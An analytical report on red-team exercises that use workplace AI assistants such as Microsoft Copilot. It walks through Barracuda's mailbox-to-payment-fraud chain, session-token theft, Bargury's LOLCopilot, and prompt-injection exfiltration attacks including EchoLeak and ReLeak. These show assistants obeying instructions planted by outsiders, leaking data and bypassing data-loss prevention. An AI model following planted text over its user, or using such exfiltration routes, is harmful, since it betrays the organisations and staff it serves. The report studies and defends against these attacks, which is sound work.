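# Red-team exercises that use an AI assistant to reach further into an organisation: methods, scope and disclosure

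## What is a red-team exercise, and what changes when the target has an AI assistant?

A red-team exercise is an attack that an organisation authorises on itself to test its defences. The attackers, called the red team, act as a real adversary would and try to reach something that matters, such as the payroll or the chief executive's mail. The organisation learns how far an intruder could get and whether anyone would notice. The practice began in military planning. WTOP (2026), a Washington news station drawing on the World Economic Forum, traces its spread to the Cold War, when the US military used designated "enemy" teams to challenge its own strategies.

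Many organisations now give their staff an AI assistant that can search mail, files and calendars, and some red teams have begun to use it in their attacks. An assistant can find in seconds what an intruder would otherwise look for by hand. It will sometimes also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a message.

In its glossary of official security terms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a *red team* demonstrates what a successful attack would do to the organisation and what works for the defenders. It defines a *red team exercise* as one that targets the organisation's missions or business processes under conditions that reflect the real world. An exercise that ends in a misdirected payment fits this definition, even if all the software involved worked as its makers intended.

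A red-team exercise would be a crime without permission. That permission is given in the rules of engagement, a written agreement on what the red team may touch, how and when it may do so, and when it must stop.

### Penetration tests, bug bounties and tests of a model's answers

Security firms often sell penetration tests and red-team exercises under the same name. A definition that NIST repeats in several publications describes penetration testing as an attempt by assessors, working under specific constraints, to defeat the security features of a system. The test produces a list of weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The tester may begin with full knowledge of the design and do much of the work in a laboratory. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST's catalogue of safeguards, describes a red-team exercise as testing the organisation's ability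 to defend itself as well as the system. The exercise can include deceiving people by email, telephone or in conversation.

*How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026), by the consultancy SpecterOps, distinguishes red-team exercises from penetration tests by their purpose. A penetration test checks whether someone can exploit a weakness, and the testers do not hide because hiding would only slow them down. A red-team exercise checks whether the defenders would detect and respond to someone exploiting it, so the defenders do not know that it is happening. SpecterOps also complains that vendors use "red team" for almost any offensive test. The label on a published exercise is therefore weak evidence of what the exercise measured. A demonstration in which no defender had a chance to react can establish that an attack path exists, but not whether a working security team would have stopped the attack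 partway.

A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities in its products. The vendor's permission normally doesn't extend to its customers' staff or data. A researcher who earns a bounty for a flaw in a mail assistant has shown that the flaw exists, but not whether a particular company would have caught someone using it.

AI developers also use "red teaming" to mean attempts to make a language model produce harmful answers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) lists offensive content as one possible result of a manipulated prompt, along with the disclosure of confidential information and unintended effects in connected systems. A tester needs only the model to look for offensive content, but an assistant that refuses every offensive request could still send a confidential contract to the wrong person. Leaks and effects in connected systems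 depend on what the model can reach, so the tester also has to examine accounts, permissions and tools.

### A stolen mailbox and a false invoice

The vocabulary of these exercises is easiest to learn from business email compromise, an attack with no AI in it. This fraud targets people whose ordinary work includes transferring money. Often the fraudster first takes over a genuine email account, by deceiving its owner or by breaking in, and then uses it to obtain a payment. *Business Email Compromise* (2024), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), reports worldwide exposed losses of about $55.5 billion from 305,033 incidents between October 2013 and December 2023. That total draws on police reports, banks' filings and victims' complaints; complaints made directly to IC3 account for about $21.7 billion of losses. For 2025 alone, IC3 lists losses of $3 billion, second only to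 investment fraud among all crime types.

Darktrace, a security vendor, describes an attacker who gained control of a mailbox at an academic institution. Using only the mailbox owner's permissions, the attacker read the mail and found a genuine email thread about an invoice from Siemens. The attacker copied the invoice's format, changed the bank details and prepared to send the result to the accounts team from a domain that differed from Siemens's own only in its last two letters. This step required no permission inside the institution, since anyone can register a domain and send mail from it. The institution lost $60,000 through a payment that relied on the accounts team's authority to pay suppliers.

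In red-team terms, the mailbox was the starting access, meaning what the attacker holds when the exercise begins. The steps formed a chain, with each making the next possible. The attacker found the thread in the mailbox and used it to produce a believable invoice, which persuaded the accounts team to pay. NIST's glossary describes the same logic in technical attacks, where testers look for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access together than any one would alone.

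The attacker in Darktrace's case never took over a second account. If the attacker had used the mailbox to take over a finance officer's account, that would have been lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised account or system to others in the same organisation. The original mailbox would have been the pivot, the base for reaching the next account. According to the *Lateral Movement* entry in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the non-profit MITRE, reaching an objective often involves pivoting through several systems and accounts. The entry also covers intruders who use legitimate credentials and tools already present on a network, and an AI assistant is one such tool.

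Starting access changes what an attacker can do. Microsoft (2026) described an invoice-fraud campaign in which the attackers had none. They put chief executives' names in the display name, reply-to name and signature of messages that "approved" an invoice. The messages came from look-alike domains the attackers controlled, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had compromised the legitimate organisations named in them. A careful recipient could expose such a message by checking the sender's address, but that check fails when the request comes from the executive's real mailbox. IC3's advice to confirm any change of account details through a second channel, such as a telephone call, works in both situations because it does not depend on where the message came from.

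In an assumed breach, the organisation gives the red team its starting access, such as a mailbox that the team could otherwise spend weeks trying to get into. TrustedSec's *Assumed Breach* justifies this partly by cost, because stealth takes time, better detection makes it take longer, and although some clients readily pay for months of work, others cannot afford it. SpecterOps argues that no organisation can keep every intruder out, and that testing the way in can use up much of an engagement without showing what happens after an intruder arrives. Sophos sells a two-week exercise of this type that begins from a compromised computer or stolen credentials for remote access. An assumed breach does not test how hard the starting access would have been to obtain.

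### How a workplace assistant reaches an organisation's data

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, is the example here because Microsoft documents its permissions in detail. When an employee types a request, Copilot first searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the interface to the organisation's emails, chats and documents. It adds what it finds to the request, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the enlarged prompt to the language model. The model generates an answer from that text, and Copilot returns it to the employee's application. All the text the model works from to produce an answer is its context, which can include text from a colleague's email alongside the employee's own request.

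Copilot can retrieve only what the signed-in user has permission to see. This is the principle of delegated permissions, under which an application acts on behalf of a user. Microsoft contrasts them with application permissions, which let a program act in its own name with no user present. Both kinds include a permission called Files.Read.All. A program that holds it as a delegated permission can read every file the current user could open, while a program that holds it as an application permission can read every file in the organisation. Delegated access to an item requires both that someone has allowed the application to make that type of request and that the user has the right to that item.

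That overlap can still be large. Microsoft says that Copilot shows organisational data to anyone with at least view permission, and it urges customers to use the permission settings in their file stores to ensure that only the right people have access. Employees commonly have permission to view folders they do not know exist. Before the assistant was introduced, those folders were partly protected because they were hard to find. An assistant that can search everything the user may see, in response to a plain-language question, removes most of that protection without changing any permissions.

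Some assistants can also send messages, change settings or query other systems. They do this through tools, which are functions that the software around the model runs when the model's output calls for them. Microsoft says that Copilot shares data with and searches only the agents and connectors that an administrator has enabled. An agent here is an add-on assistant for a particular task, and a connector brings in data from outside Microsoft's services. To find out what an assistant could do to an organisation, a red team therefore needs to list both what the user can read and which tools the administrator has enabled.

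### The assistant as an intruder's tool and as a misled deputy

An intruder who already controls an employee's account can ask that employee's AI assistant questions. The assistant works as designed, answering a signed-in account with information that account may see. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) argues from an exercise of this type that the assistant adds speed and scale to the intruder's work but creates no new privileges. The intruder could have learned the same things by reading the mailbox, given enough time.

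An outsider who controls no account must instead place text where an assistant will read it. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the assistant follows instructions hidden in the content it processes as if the user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores applicants' CVs. An applicant with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it, and the system complies.

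Computer scientists have long known about this kind of problem. In 1988, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* told a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not change. In the attack, as UT Austin's *Confused Deputy* lecture slides describe it, a user names the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allows this because the compiler has permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. The compiler had authority from both the user and the administrator, and nothing linked each action to the source that authorised it.

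The flaw in Hardy's compiler can be fixed by giving the program, with each request, a handle to the one file that the requester is entitled to use, and having it act only through that handle. David C doubts that language models have an equivalent fix. A database can keep commands apart from data because it processes them differently, whereas a model receives both as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Training and markers can make a model less likely to obey instructions in retrieved content, but the underlying technology still does not separate instructions from data. David C therefore calls models "inherently confusable" and suspects that nobody will ever fully remove the weakness. This argument is based on how models work and does not provide a rate at which attacks succeed, but it gives designers a reason to plan for some attacks succeeding.

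The red team's starting access has to fit the role in which the assistant is being tested. If the exercise tests the assistant as an intruder's tool, the organisation must give the red team a working account, because the team can't query the assistant without one. If it tests the assistant as a misled deputy, the team may need only to send an email from outside that the assistant will later read. Giving the team a mailbox in that case would spoil the result, because the team could then read directly what it was supposed to obtain by deception.

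The two kinds of attack need different defences. Copilot is subject to multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and Conditional Access, a set of rules that can refuse sign-ins from unapproved devices. These controls can keep an intruder out of an account and its assistant, but they don't stop an injected instruction, because the legitimate employee has already passed every check when the assistant reads the hostile text. Against injection, David C recommends safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model generates. One is to reduce an assistant's privileges to those of whoever wrote the content it is processing, a rule David C takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power than the stranger. David C also advises logging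 the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones can give early warning.

Tighter file permissions help against both an intruder with a stolen account and an outsider who depends on prompt injection, because they limit what any assistant can retrieve. Switching the assistant off stops the outsider's attack entirely, but the intruder loses only a fast search tool and still has access to the mailbox.

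The roles can also combine in one attack. An intruder with a single stolen account might plant instructions in a shared document that a colleague's assistant later reads. The assistant would then act with the permissions the colleague had delegated to it, which the intruder never held. The stolen account only let the intruder edit the document, so a report that attributes the whole result to "a compromised mailbox" would hide the step where the intruder began using someone else's access.

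## How does one stolen mailbox become a company-wide compromise?

In August 2026 Barracuda, an email security company, published an exercise in which its red team used one employee's mailbox to misdirect a payment of $247,500. Microsoft Copilot did much of the searching and drafting. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, describes the exercise as part of Barracuda's research for that summer's Black Hat USA, a large security conference. Barracuda set out the steps in order, so readers can check which ones needed the assistant.

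### From an employee's mailbox to a redirected payment

The red team began with control of the employee's mailbox, which made the exercise an assumed breach. Barracuda presents it as the sequel to a June exercise in which the same team gained a first account by phishing. From the start, the team could read whatever the employee could read and ask the employee's Copilot questions.

The team first hid its presence, as it did again later in the attack, and then asked Copilot about the organisation. An outsider would struggle to identify who controlled money from months of conversations in a mailbox. Copilot summarised the company's structure and the employee's current conversations, including one with the chief executive. This step relied only on the employee's permission to read their own mail and the company's organisation chart.

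Copilot then drafted a message to the chief executive in the employee's writing style, using details from that conversation. The team added a link disguised as an invoice and sent the message from the employee's real address. Any employee may write to a colleague, so the team needed no further permission.

The chief executive clicked the link and signed in through a page, unaware that the team controlled it. The page relayed the sign-in to Microsoft and captured the session token that Microsoft returned. A session token is the proof of sign-in that a browser keeps so the user does not have to enter a password on every page. Anyone with a copy is treated as signed in, so the team was able to move laterally to a second account despite multifactor authentication.

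The team asked Copilot for an overview of recent financial mail in the chief executive's mailbox. The answer included a contract payment of $247,500 that was awaiting final approval. Copilot drafted a request in the chief executive's style, asking the finance team to change the recipient's bank details before the payment went out. Finance made the change and sent the money to the account the team had named.

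| Step | What the red team needed | What Copilot did | Could a person do it by hand? | Ordinary control that could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold an employee's mailbox | Starting access, which the exercise granted | Nothing | Yes, by phishing | Sign-in with a security key |
| Map the organisation and choose the chief executive | The employee's permission to read mail and the organisation chart | Summarised roles and current conversations | Yes, by searching and reading | Detection of the intruder's sign-in |
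| Write to the chief executive as the employee | The employee's old mail and right to send | Drafted the message in the employee's style | Yes | A check on links in internal mail |
| Take over the chief executive's session | A click and a completed sign-in | Nothing | Yes, with ordinary phishing tools | Sign-in with a security key |
| Find the pending transfer | The chief executive's permission to read financial mail | Summarised invoices and transfers | Yes, by keyword search | Detection of the intruder's sign-in |
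| Ask finance to change the bank details | The chief executive's right to send | Drafted the request in the chief executive's style | Yes | A rule that finance never accepts new bank details by email |
| Change the details and release the payment | The finance team's authority over payments | Nothing | Finance staff did this themselves | A call to a known number before any change |

"Company-wide" needs some qualification. At the end, the team controlled two mailboxes but not the company's servers or its other accounts. However, it could give orders in the chief executive's name, and one such order was enough to cause a large loss.

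### Why the session theft and the payment did not depend on Copilot

The team's access grew most when it took over the chief executive's session. Copilot wrote the message that persuaded the chief executive to click, but it had no part in capturing the session. The team could capture it because the company's sign-in method allowed a fake page to relay the sign-in.

Barracuda's *The Red Team Report* (2026), on the June exercise, describes the same theft carried out without a victim's assistant. The team used a widely available language model to write a fake notice about a shared document. The message arrived at 21:14, and the victim clicked at 21:35. Two minutes later the team had a working session, and by 21:40 it also had lasting access to the victim's computer. The "five minutes" in Barracuda's summary start at the click, 21 minutes after the message arrived. That speed depended on the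 victim completing each stage within about a minute.

Criminals use this technique too. In a phishing campaign that Microsoft (2026) observed between 14 and 16 April 2026, attackers intercepted sign-ins as they happened, which got them past multifactor authentication that was not phishing-resistant. A security key resists this attack because it works only with the genuine site's address, so a fake page receives nothing useful to relay. The protection holds as long as the account doesn't also accept a weaker method.

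Barracuda put security keys first in its advice in June. The attack in its August report depends on the same kind of theft, but the report does not mention security keys and recommends the company's own products instead. Underhill adds phishing-resistant authentication to the list of defences and says the researchers also recommend a second check on financial transactions.

That second check applies to the other step Copilot did not perform. The finance team already had the authority to change a recipient's details and pay. Copilot's draft may have made the request more convincing, but the request worked because finance accepted new bank details by email. Barracuda does not say who gave the final approval, or whether that person could see that the details had changed. The telephone check that IC3 recommends would have exposed the fraud however well Copilot imitated the chief executive.

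Payment fraud of this kind works without a workplace assistant. The intruder in Darktrace's case found the invoice thread without one, and the fraudsters in the campaign Microsoft described did not even need a stolen mailbox. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they sent more than a million messages in early August 2026, telling accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000. Microsoft saw signs that AI had helped to write the messages, but the attackers had no access to the victims' own assistants.

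### The evidence that Copilot made the attack faster

Barracuda's report claims that an assistant adds speed but no new privileges. The only timing it gives in support is that Copilot produced the overview of financial mail "within seconds". It does not give the length of the whole attack or the time a person would have needed for the same search.

Cyber Security News (2026) wrote that finding the transfer would have taken a human attacker hours of manual searching, but Barracuda's report gives no evidence for that figure. Intruders can search a mailbox by keyword instead of reading all of it. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) describes intruders before AI assistants searching stolen mailboxes for terms such as "wire transfer". One question to Copilot should therefore be compared with a few keyword searches, and for a pending payment the difference might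 be minutes.

Copilot probably saves more time on questions that have no obvious keyword, such as who influences whom in a company, or which current conversation would make a request for money look natural. Barracuda's exercise included questions of this type, but the team did not time them.

Even if Copilot saved a lot of time on searching and drafting, the attack might not be much shorter, because the team still had to wait for the chief executive to click and for the finance team to act. In the June exercise, the wait for the click lasted four times as long as everything the team did afterwards. Still, saving a few minutes could matter to an intruder whom defenders are about to discover. Daniel Avulov, a researcher on Barracuda's red team, said in IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* that assistants improve "both the quality and speed of an attack", and advised defenders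 to detect intruders as quickly as possible.

The claim about quality is also untested. Barracuda says that the message to the chief executive was far more likely to succeed because of its context and trusted sender. That is plausible, but the stolen mailbox already provided the trusted sender, and a careful person could have taken the context from the same email thread. To measure what Copilot's imitation of the employee's style added, the team would have had to send comparable messages with and without it to people unaware of the test.

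The report describes one successful chain but does not give the number of attempts. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one success does not show how often Copilot would find the transfer. There was also no run without AI, which would be needed to measure the assistant's contribution.

Barracuda calls the exercise a "controlled proof-of-concept" but does not say how much mail the accounts held, which protections were switched on or whether any defenders were watching. The payment was for a contract with Lackawanna County, the part of Pennsylvania where the sitcom *The Office* takes place, and an email address in the report uses the name of a fictional company from the same series. The mail was therefore probably invented, at least in part. Barracuda calls the discovery of the transfer "significant and unexpected", but if the team's colleagues wrote the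 mail, someone put the transfer there to be found. An intruder in a real executive's mailbox might not find a payment that could still be redirected.

The report also doesn't say who played the chief executive and the finance team. If they were colleagues who knew the plan, their compliance isn't evidence of how often real staff would comply. The exercise does show that Copilot, used from accounts the team had taken over, answered the team's questions and wrote the drafts rather than refusing.

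Barracuda has a commercial interest in the result because it sells email filtering and a monitoring service. The August report says that together these ensure that its customers' defences catch this attack, but it contains no test of that claim. One of the two products is an email gateway, which normally inspects mail entering or leaving an organisation, whereas the message to the chief executive went from one internal mailbox to another. Help Net Security's *Barracuda introduces AI-powered email security with automated threat response* (2026) shows that the June findings also came out alongside a new product. The same announcement says that one in seven compromised accounts is now used to launch further attacks. By Barracuda's own figure, most stolen accounts do not start a chain, although the company expects the share that do to rise.

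An intruder can also bring their own AI. *Barracuda Hacked Amid Surge in Artex-Powered Cyberattacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Barracuda was hacked in November 2026 in an attack that used Artex, an AI framework for penetration testing. A separate model could draft a message in an employee's style from a few samples of their mail. But the workplace assistant is already connected to the organisation's data, so it helps an intruder more by searching than by drafting messages.

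### What other red teams found by searching

Pen Test Partners, a security firm, has used the AI agents in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents, to search during red-team engagements for clients. A default agent answers questions about the documents on one site. The firm reports that it met these agents most often, and that organisations often did not realise they had them. Its team treated them as a "more intelligent" search tool.

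Pen Test Partners reports that the agents helped its team find passwords, other secrets and old penetration-test reports that could point to weaknesses. Each search relied on the compromised user's permission to read the site. These finds could take an intruder further into a company than the invoice fraud Barracuda describes, because a password left in a shared document may open another system without another phishing message. Pen Test Partners gives no timings or number of engagements, but it was working in real organisations where nobody had planted the documents for the exercise.

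Office 365 for IT Pros, a publication for administrators of Microsoft's services, argues that the danger has been exaggerated. Its article *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) points out that the attacker must first sign in to a licensed user's account, and that such a compromise is serious with or without Copilot, but it accepts that Copilot "undoubtedly" makes searching much easier. A follow-up, *Why Copilot Access to “Restricted” Passwords Isn’t as Big an Issue*, says that the test depends on three assumptions: a compromised organisation, poor management and a failure to use the available protective tools.

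The first assumption describes the access that an assumed-breach exercise starts with. Whether management is poor and tools go unused depends on the organisation, and Pen Test Partners' clients had evidently left passwords where ordinary users could read them. The objection does point to a remedy, since an organisation that removes passwords from shared documents and narrows access to those documents takes away most of what these searches would find.

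*Trustwave SpiderLabs’ Red Team Flight Tests Microsoft Copilot*, now published under the name of the security company LevelBlue, describes how a Trustwave red team spent several weeks planning and carrying out a search for flaws in Copilot itself. The testers tried to make Copilot write malicious code or reveal confidential information, and they found no vulnerability. But they found that Copilot could quickly identify places where permissions were too broad, which would help an intruder who was already inside.

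The testers also noticed that Copilot sometimes invented a convincing answer when it had no definite one, so an intruder could waste time on a weakness that did not exist. In a chain like Barracuda's, an invented payment or a wrong name might make the next message look suspicious to its recipient. Published demonstrations tend to show successful runs, and LevelBlue's is the only one of these accounts to discuss such errors.

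Security companies disagree about how visible these searches are to defenders. Varonis argues that browsing by hand leaves many records of opened files and folders, while the same search through Copilot appears as a few queries, so monitoring rules that cover only file access may miss it. Varonis sells software that reduces excess permissions, and its comparison contains no measurements. Avulov told IDM that attack patterns remain the same and that defenders should use the monitoring data they already have.

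Both can be right about different steps. A stolen session may show up as a sign-in from an unusual place whether or not the intruder later uses Copilot. Detecting the search may require checking Copilot's records, and LevelBlue recommends reviewing its prompts and usage logs for unusual activity. In Barracuda's chain, the intruder's sign-ins came before the searches, so defenders had two chances to intervene before the request reached finance.

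### Bargury's demonstrations in 2024 and the question of new privileges

Most of Barracuda's uses of Copilot had been demonstrated two years earlier. Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect who co-founded the security company Zenity, demonstrated attacks on Copilot at Black Hat USA in August 2024. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists three demonstrations that started from an account the attacker already controlled and three in which an outsider manipulated the victim's Copilot.

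Bargury also released LOLCopilot, a tool for red teams. From a compromised account, it identified the user's closest collaborators, found the latest exchange with each and drafted a reply in the user's style. Barracuda's team did much the same for one target, the chief executive. LOLCopilot could do it for every collaborator, so it is better evidence than the 2026 exercise that assistants let attackers target more people. Bargury's work with the tool did not show how many recipients would have believed the messages.

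Bargury's Black Hat slides, *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, include a scorecard halfway through. It lists two successes from a compromised account, learning about the user and bypassing data-loss prevention, the rules meant to stop sensitive material from leaving an organisation. It lists initial access and taking data out as failures. A later scorecard adds automated phishing of colleagues to the successes and repeats both failures. Bargury told Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, that the research had found ten separate security mechanisms in Copilot, which examined inputs, outputs and many of the steps between.

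Later in the talk, Bargury showed attacks by outsiders who had no account. In one, an employee asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details, and Copilot gave the attacker's details from an email the attacker had sent. The slides also show a way to leak the answer to a yes-or-no question out of the organisation. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, notes that these were proofs of concept, not evidence that criminals were widely using Copilot this way. Microsoft said it was working with Bargury on the vulnerabilities.

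Bargury's company argues that an assistant gives an intruder more than speed. Zenity Labs' *A Summary of Zenity Research Published at BlackHat 2024* (2024) says that attackers in a compromised account gain "new capabilities they did not have before". Its main example is collecting sensitive data while bypassing data-loss prevention and systems that watch for unusual behaviour. Lazzaro goes further and reports that Bargury made Copilot reveal information the user had no permission to view.

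The slides support a narrower claim than Lazzaro's. Their scorecards list a way round data-loss prevention, and the slides before them cover sensitivity labels, which are tags that determine how software protects a document. An assistant that repeats a labelled document's contents without the label helps someone who can read the document but is not supposed to copy it, but it does not let that person read documents that were previously closed to them. Microsoft says in its own comparison of workplace assistants that Copilot has no access to a file when the user has none.

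"No new privileges" therefore fairly describes what Copilot could read in Barracuda's exercise, where the team gained further reading rights only by stealing the second session. It is too reassuring as a general rule about assistants, because organisations also rely on controls over what people do with material they are allowed to read, and Bargury's demonstration shows that an assistant can weaken those controls. Barracuda did not test whether Copilot's protections for labelled documents had improved since 2024.

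In 2024, Copilot's hidden instructions, which Bargury's team extracted, described its actions as "limited to the chat box". It could find information and write a draft, but the user or a separate tool had to do the rest. By 2026, Copilot could also carry out some actions in the mailbox for Barracuda's team. This is only a convenience for an intruder with a stolen account, who could already take the same actions by hand. The change matters more when an outsider controls the assistant, because the outsider has no other way to act in the account.

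Researchers have also overcome the two failures on Bargury's early scorecards. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker obtain data through Copilot by sending an email the victim did not have to open or click. Fortune (2025) called it the first known zero-click attack on an AI agent. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a 2026 case, SearchLeak, in which a single click by the victim made Copilot search mail, calendars and documents, and the results reached the attacker's server. Microsoft patched a Copilot flaw of this kind in June 2026, according to ChatAI's *Microsoft Patches Critical M365 Copilot Flaw That Could Expose Emails* (2026). Trustwave's testers had concluded that Copilot could not give an attacker a first foothold, but in these attacks the outsider obtained the data without one.

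## How can an outsider use the assistant without stealing an account?

An outsider can use indirect prompt injection, which only requires putting text where an employee's own assistant will read it. The outsider doesn't need to control an account, whereas Barracuda's red team controlled an employee's account each time it asked Copilot a question.

### Why a model mistakes planted text for instructions

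*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a review of research on prompt injection, divides the context a model receives into three parts, C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt *s* holds the developer's standing instructions, *u* is the user's message, and *d* is data the software has added, such as retrieved emails or web pages. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* only as material to work on. But as David C pointed out, the model receives all three as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

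AI developers rank the parts of a model's input by authority. In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the system prompt has more authority than the user's message, and a retrieved document has none. Developers train models to follow this ranking, but measurements show that widely used models do not do so reliably.

An attacker who uses indirect injection adds text to the data the assistant reads, looking for the text most likely to produce a response that meets the attacker's objective. Because a model's responses vary, one failed attempt with one planted email does not show that the assistant is safe. Neither a red team nor a filter can check every possible text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10^250 different texts of 50 tokens. Damianakis and Psounis argue that successful attacks follow a fairly small number of strategies, so a red team can test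 a sample of attacks from each strategy.

An injection overrides the instructions of an application or its user, whereas a jailbreak gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. An injected request may look innocent. For example, a model has no general reason to refuse to put a contract's price into a web address, but here the request is harmful because it came from a stranger.

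Damianakis and Psounis report that most researchers now agree with David C that nobody can fully remove the weakness. Planted instructions also exist outside laboratories. One scan of 1.2 billion web addresses found more than 12,000, about one in 100,000. Damianakis and Psounis also cite Google's finding that malicious planted instructions became 32% more common in the three months to February 2026. These figures count planted instructions, so they don't show how many assistants followed them.

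### The seven stages of the promptware kill chain

Security teams often describe an attack as a kill chain, a series of stages that an intruder goes through. A defender can stop the attack by blocking any stage it depends on. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, January 2026) applied this idea to prompt injection, using "promptware" to mean prompts that do the work of malicious software. The first version had five stages. The February revision (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) added stages for reconnaissance and for command and control.

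The revised paper also sorts 36 published incidents and studies by the stages each reached. The last column below is a count from its table of incidents.

| Stage | What the attacker gains | What the stage needs | Reached by, of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | A source that the assistant reads | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model does what its training or instructions should prevent | Initial access | 33 |
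| Reconnaissance | The model reveals which data and tools it can reach | A model that already follows the planted text | 1 |
| Persistence | The planted text can act again later | Somewhere lasting to keep it | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker can send new instructions | Persistence, and an assistant that fetches material from the internet | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other agents, applications or users | Shared data, or permissions that extend beyond the first application | 11 |
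| Actions on objective | Theft, fraud or another final result | Permissions and tools that allow it | 36 |

An email in a mailbox is a weak form of persistence because it affects the assistant only when a question leads the assistant to retrieve it. Persistence is stronger with an entry in the assistant's long-term memory, which goes into every conversation, whatever the user asks.

Remote control depends on persistence, because something must stay in place to receive new commands. In ZombAI, a demonstration from October 2024, a hostile web page caused ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT fetched new commands from a public page the attacker could edit. Deleting the memory entry would have ended the attacker's control.

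Several other stages are optional. An attacker who knows the product can plan every step in advance and skip reconnaissance. Lateral movement does not require persistence or remote control, and an attacker who wants only one employee's data can skip lateral movement as well.

### What the 36 incidents can show

The entries run from February 2023 to January 2026. Three reached two stages, eleven reached three, thirteen reached four, nine reached five, and none reached six or seven. That makes 22 with four or more stages, one more than the "at least twenty-one" in the abstract. The paper's figure of 15 covers only the entries from 2025 and January 2026.

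Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks have grown longer. No entry from 2023 reached four stages, but 7 of 12 from 2024 did, as did 15 of 21 since then. However, 2023 has only three entries, and the share that reached five stages barely changed after 2024, from 3 of 12 to 6 of 21.

Four stages is also a fairly easy threshold to reach. Every entry has initial access and a final result, since nobody would have written up an attack without them, and all but three have privilege escalation, so an attack usually needs only one more stage to count among the 22. For five of the 22, that stage is the weak form of persistence, in which the planted text stayed in a mailbox or shared workspace until the assistant retrieved it. Without those five, the total would be 17.

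The sample consists of prominent cases, most of them researchers' demonstrations. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, and attacks with many stages attract more attention than short ones. These cases are good evidence that each stage is possible, often against products in everyday use, but they cannot show how often criminals try such attacks or how often they succeed.

One entry does record the number of attempts. In November 2024, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000 on the 482nd attempt. Success was also rare in two public competitions, where Damianakis and Psounis found that about 2% of the distinct attack texts achieved their objective. Competitors submit many rough tries, so a skilled attacker might do better. Still, a collection in which all 36 attacks worked is little help in estimating the odds that the next one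 will.

### EchoLeak, one boundary at a time

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim's researchers took data out of Copilot by sending an email.

An outsider first sent the email to an employee, which required no permission beyond being able to email that person. Microsoft had a filter to keep planted instructions away from the model, but it didn't flag this email as an attack.

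The email then sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question it seemed relevant to. Copilot searched the mailbox with the employee's permissions and placed the email in the model's context beside internal material. The researchers had written the email to cover many topics, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it.

The model then followed the email's instruction to pick out the most sensitive information in the context. Ravia calls this a "scope violation" because text from an outsider made the model use data that only insiders were entitled to read. Hardy's compiler had the same weakness, since it used its own authority on a file that the requester could not access.

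Copilot removes links to outside addresses from its answers, but the researchers found a form of link that it missed and used it to send the data out. The answer included an image address that contained the stolen data. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee did not have to click anything.

Microsoft had restricted the sites from which Copilot's page could load images, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would pass a request on to another server. The outsider exploited both Copilot and this service to receive a request containing the stolen data. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes this as a Microsoft service fetching the data on Copilot's behalf.

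Aim's researchers first built versions of EchoLeak that required the employee to do something, such as click a link or accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. All of them used the same kind of planted email. EchoLeak became a zero-click attack only when the researchers found the route through Teams, which matters to anyone who rates such flaws by how much the victim has to do.

Although the attack was "zero-click", an employee still had to ask Copilot a question, and almost any ordinary question might do. The attack could take only what was in Copilot's context at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had retrieved, not everything the employee could open. Ravia doesn't report how often the email worked. Aim Security knew of no affected customers, and Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

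Willison (2025) used EchoLeak to illustrate what he calls the "lethal trifecta": a system has access to private data, takes in text from strangers, and can send data out. Removing any one of these would have stopped EchoLeak. Stopping the system from sending data out is usually the easiest, because an assistant whose job is to search private data needs access to it, and one that ignored all outside mail would be much less useful.

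Closing this gap has been slow. On 3 December 2026 the same research team, by then part of the security company Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a follow-up to EchoLeak. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that each again began with an unread email and an ordinary request to Copilot. The data left through an image address in one, a link to a saved file in another and code in the third. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the sandbox, the closed environment where such code runs, but the block failed.

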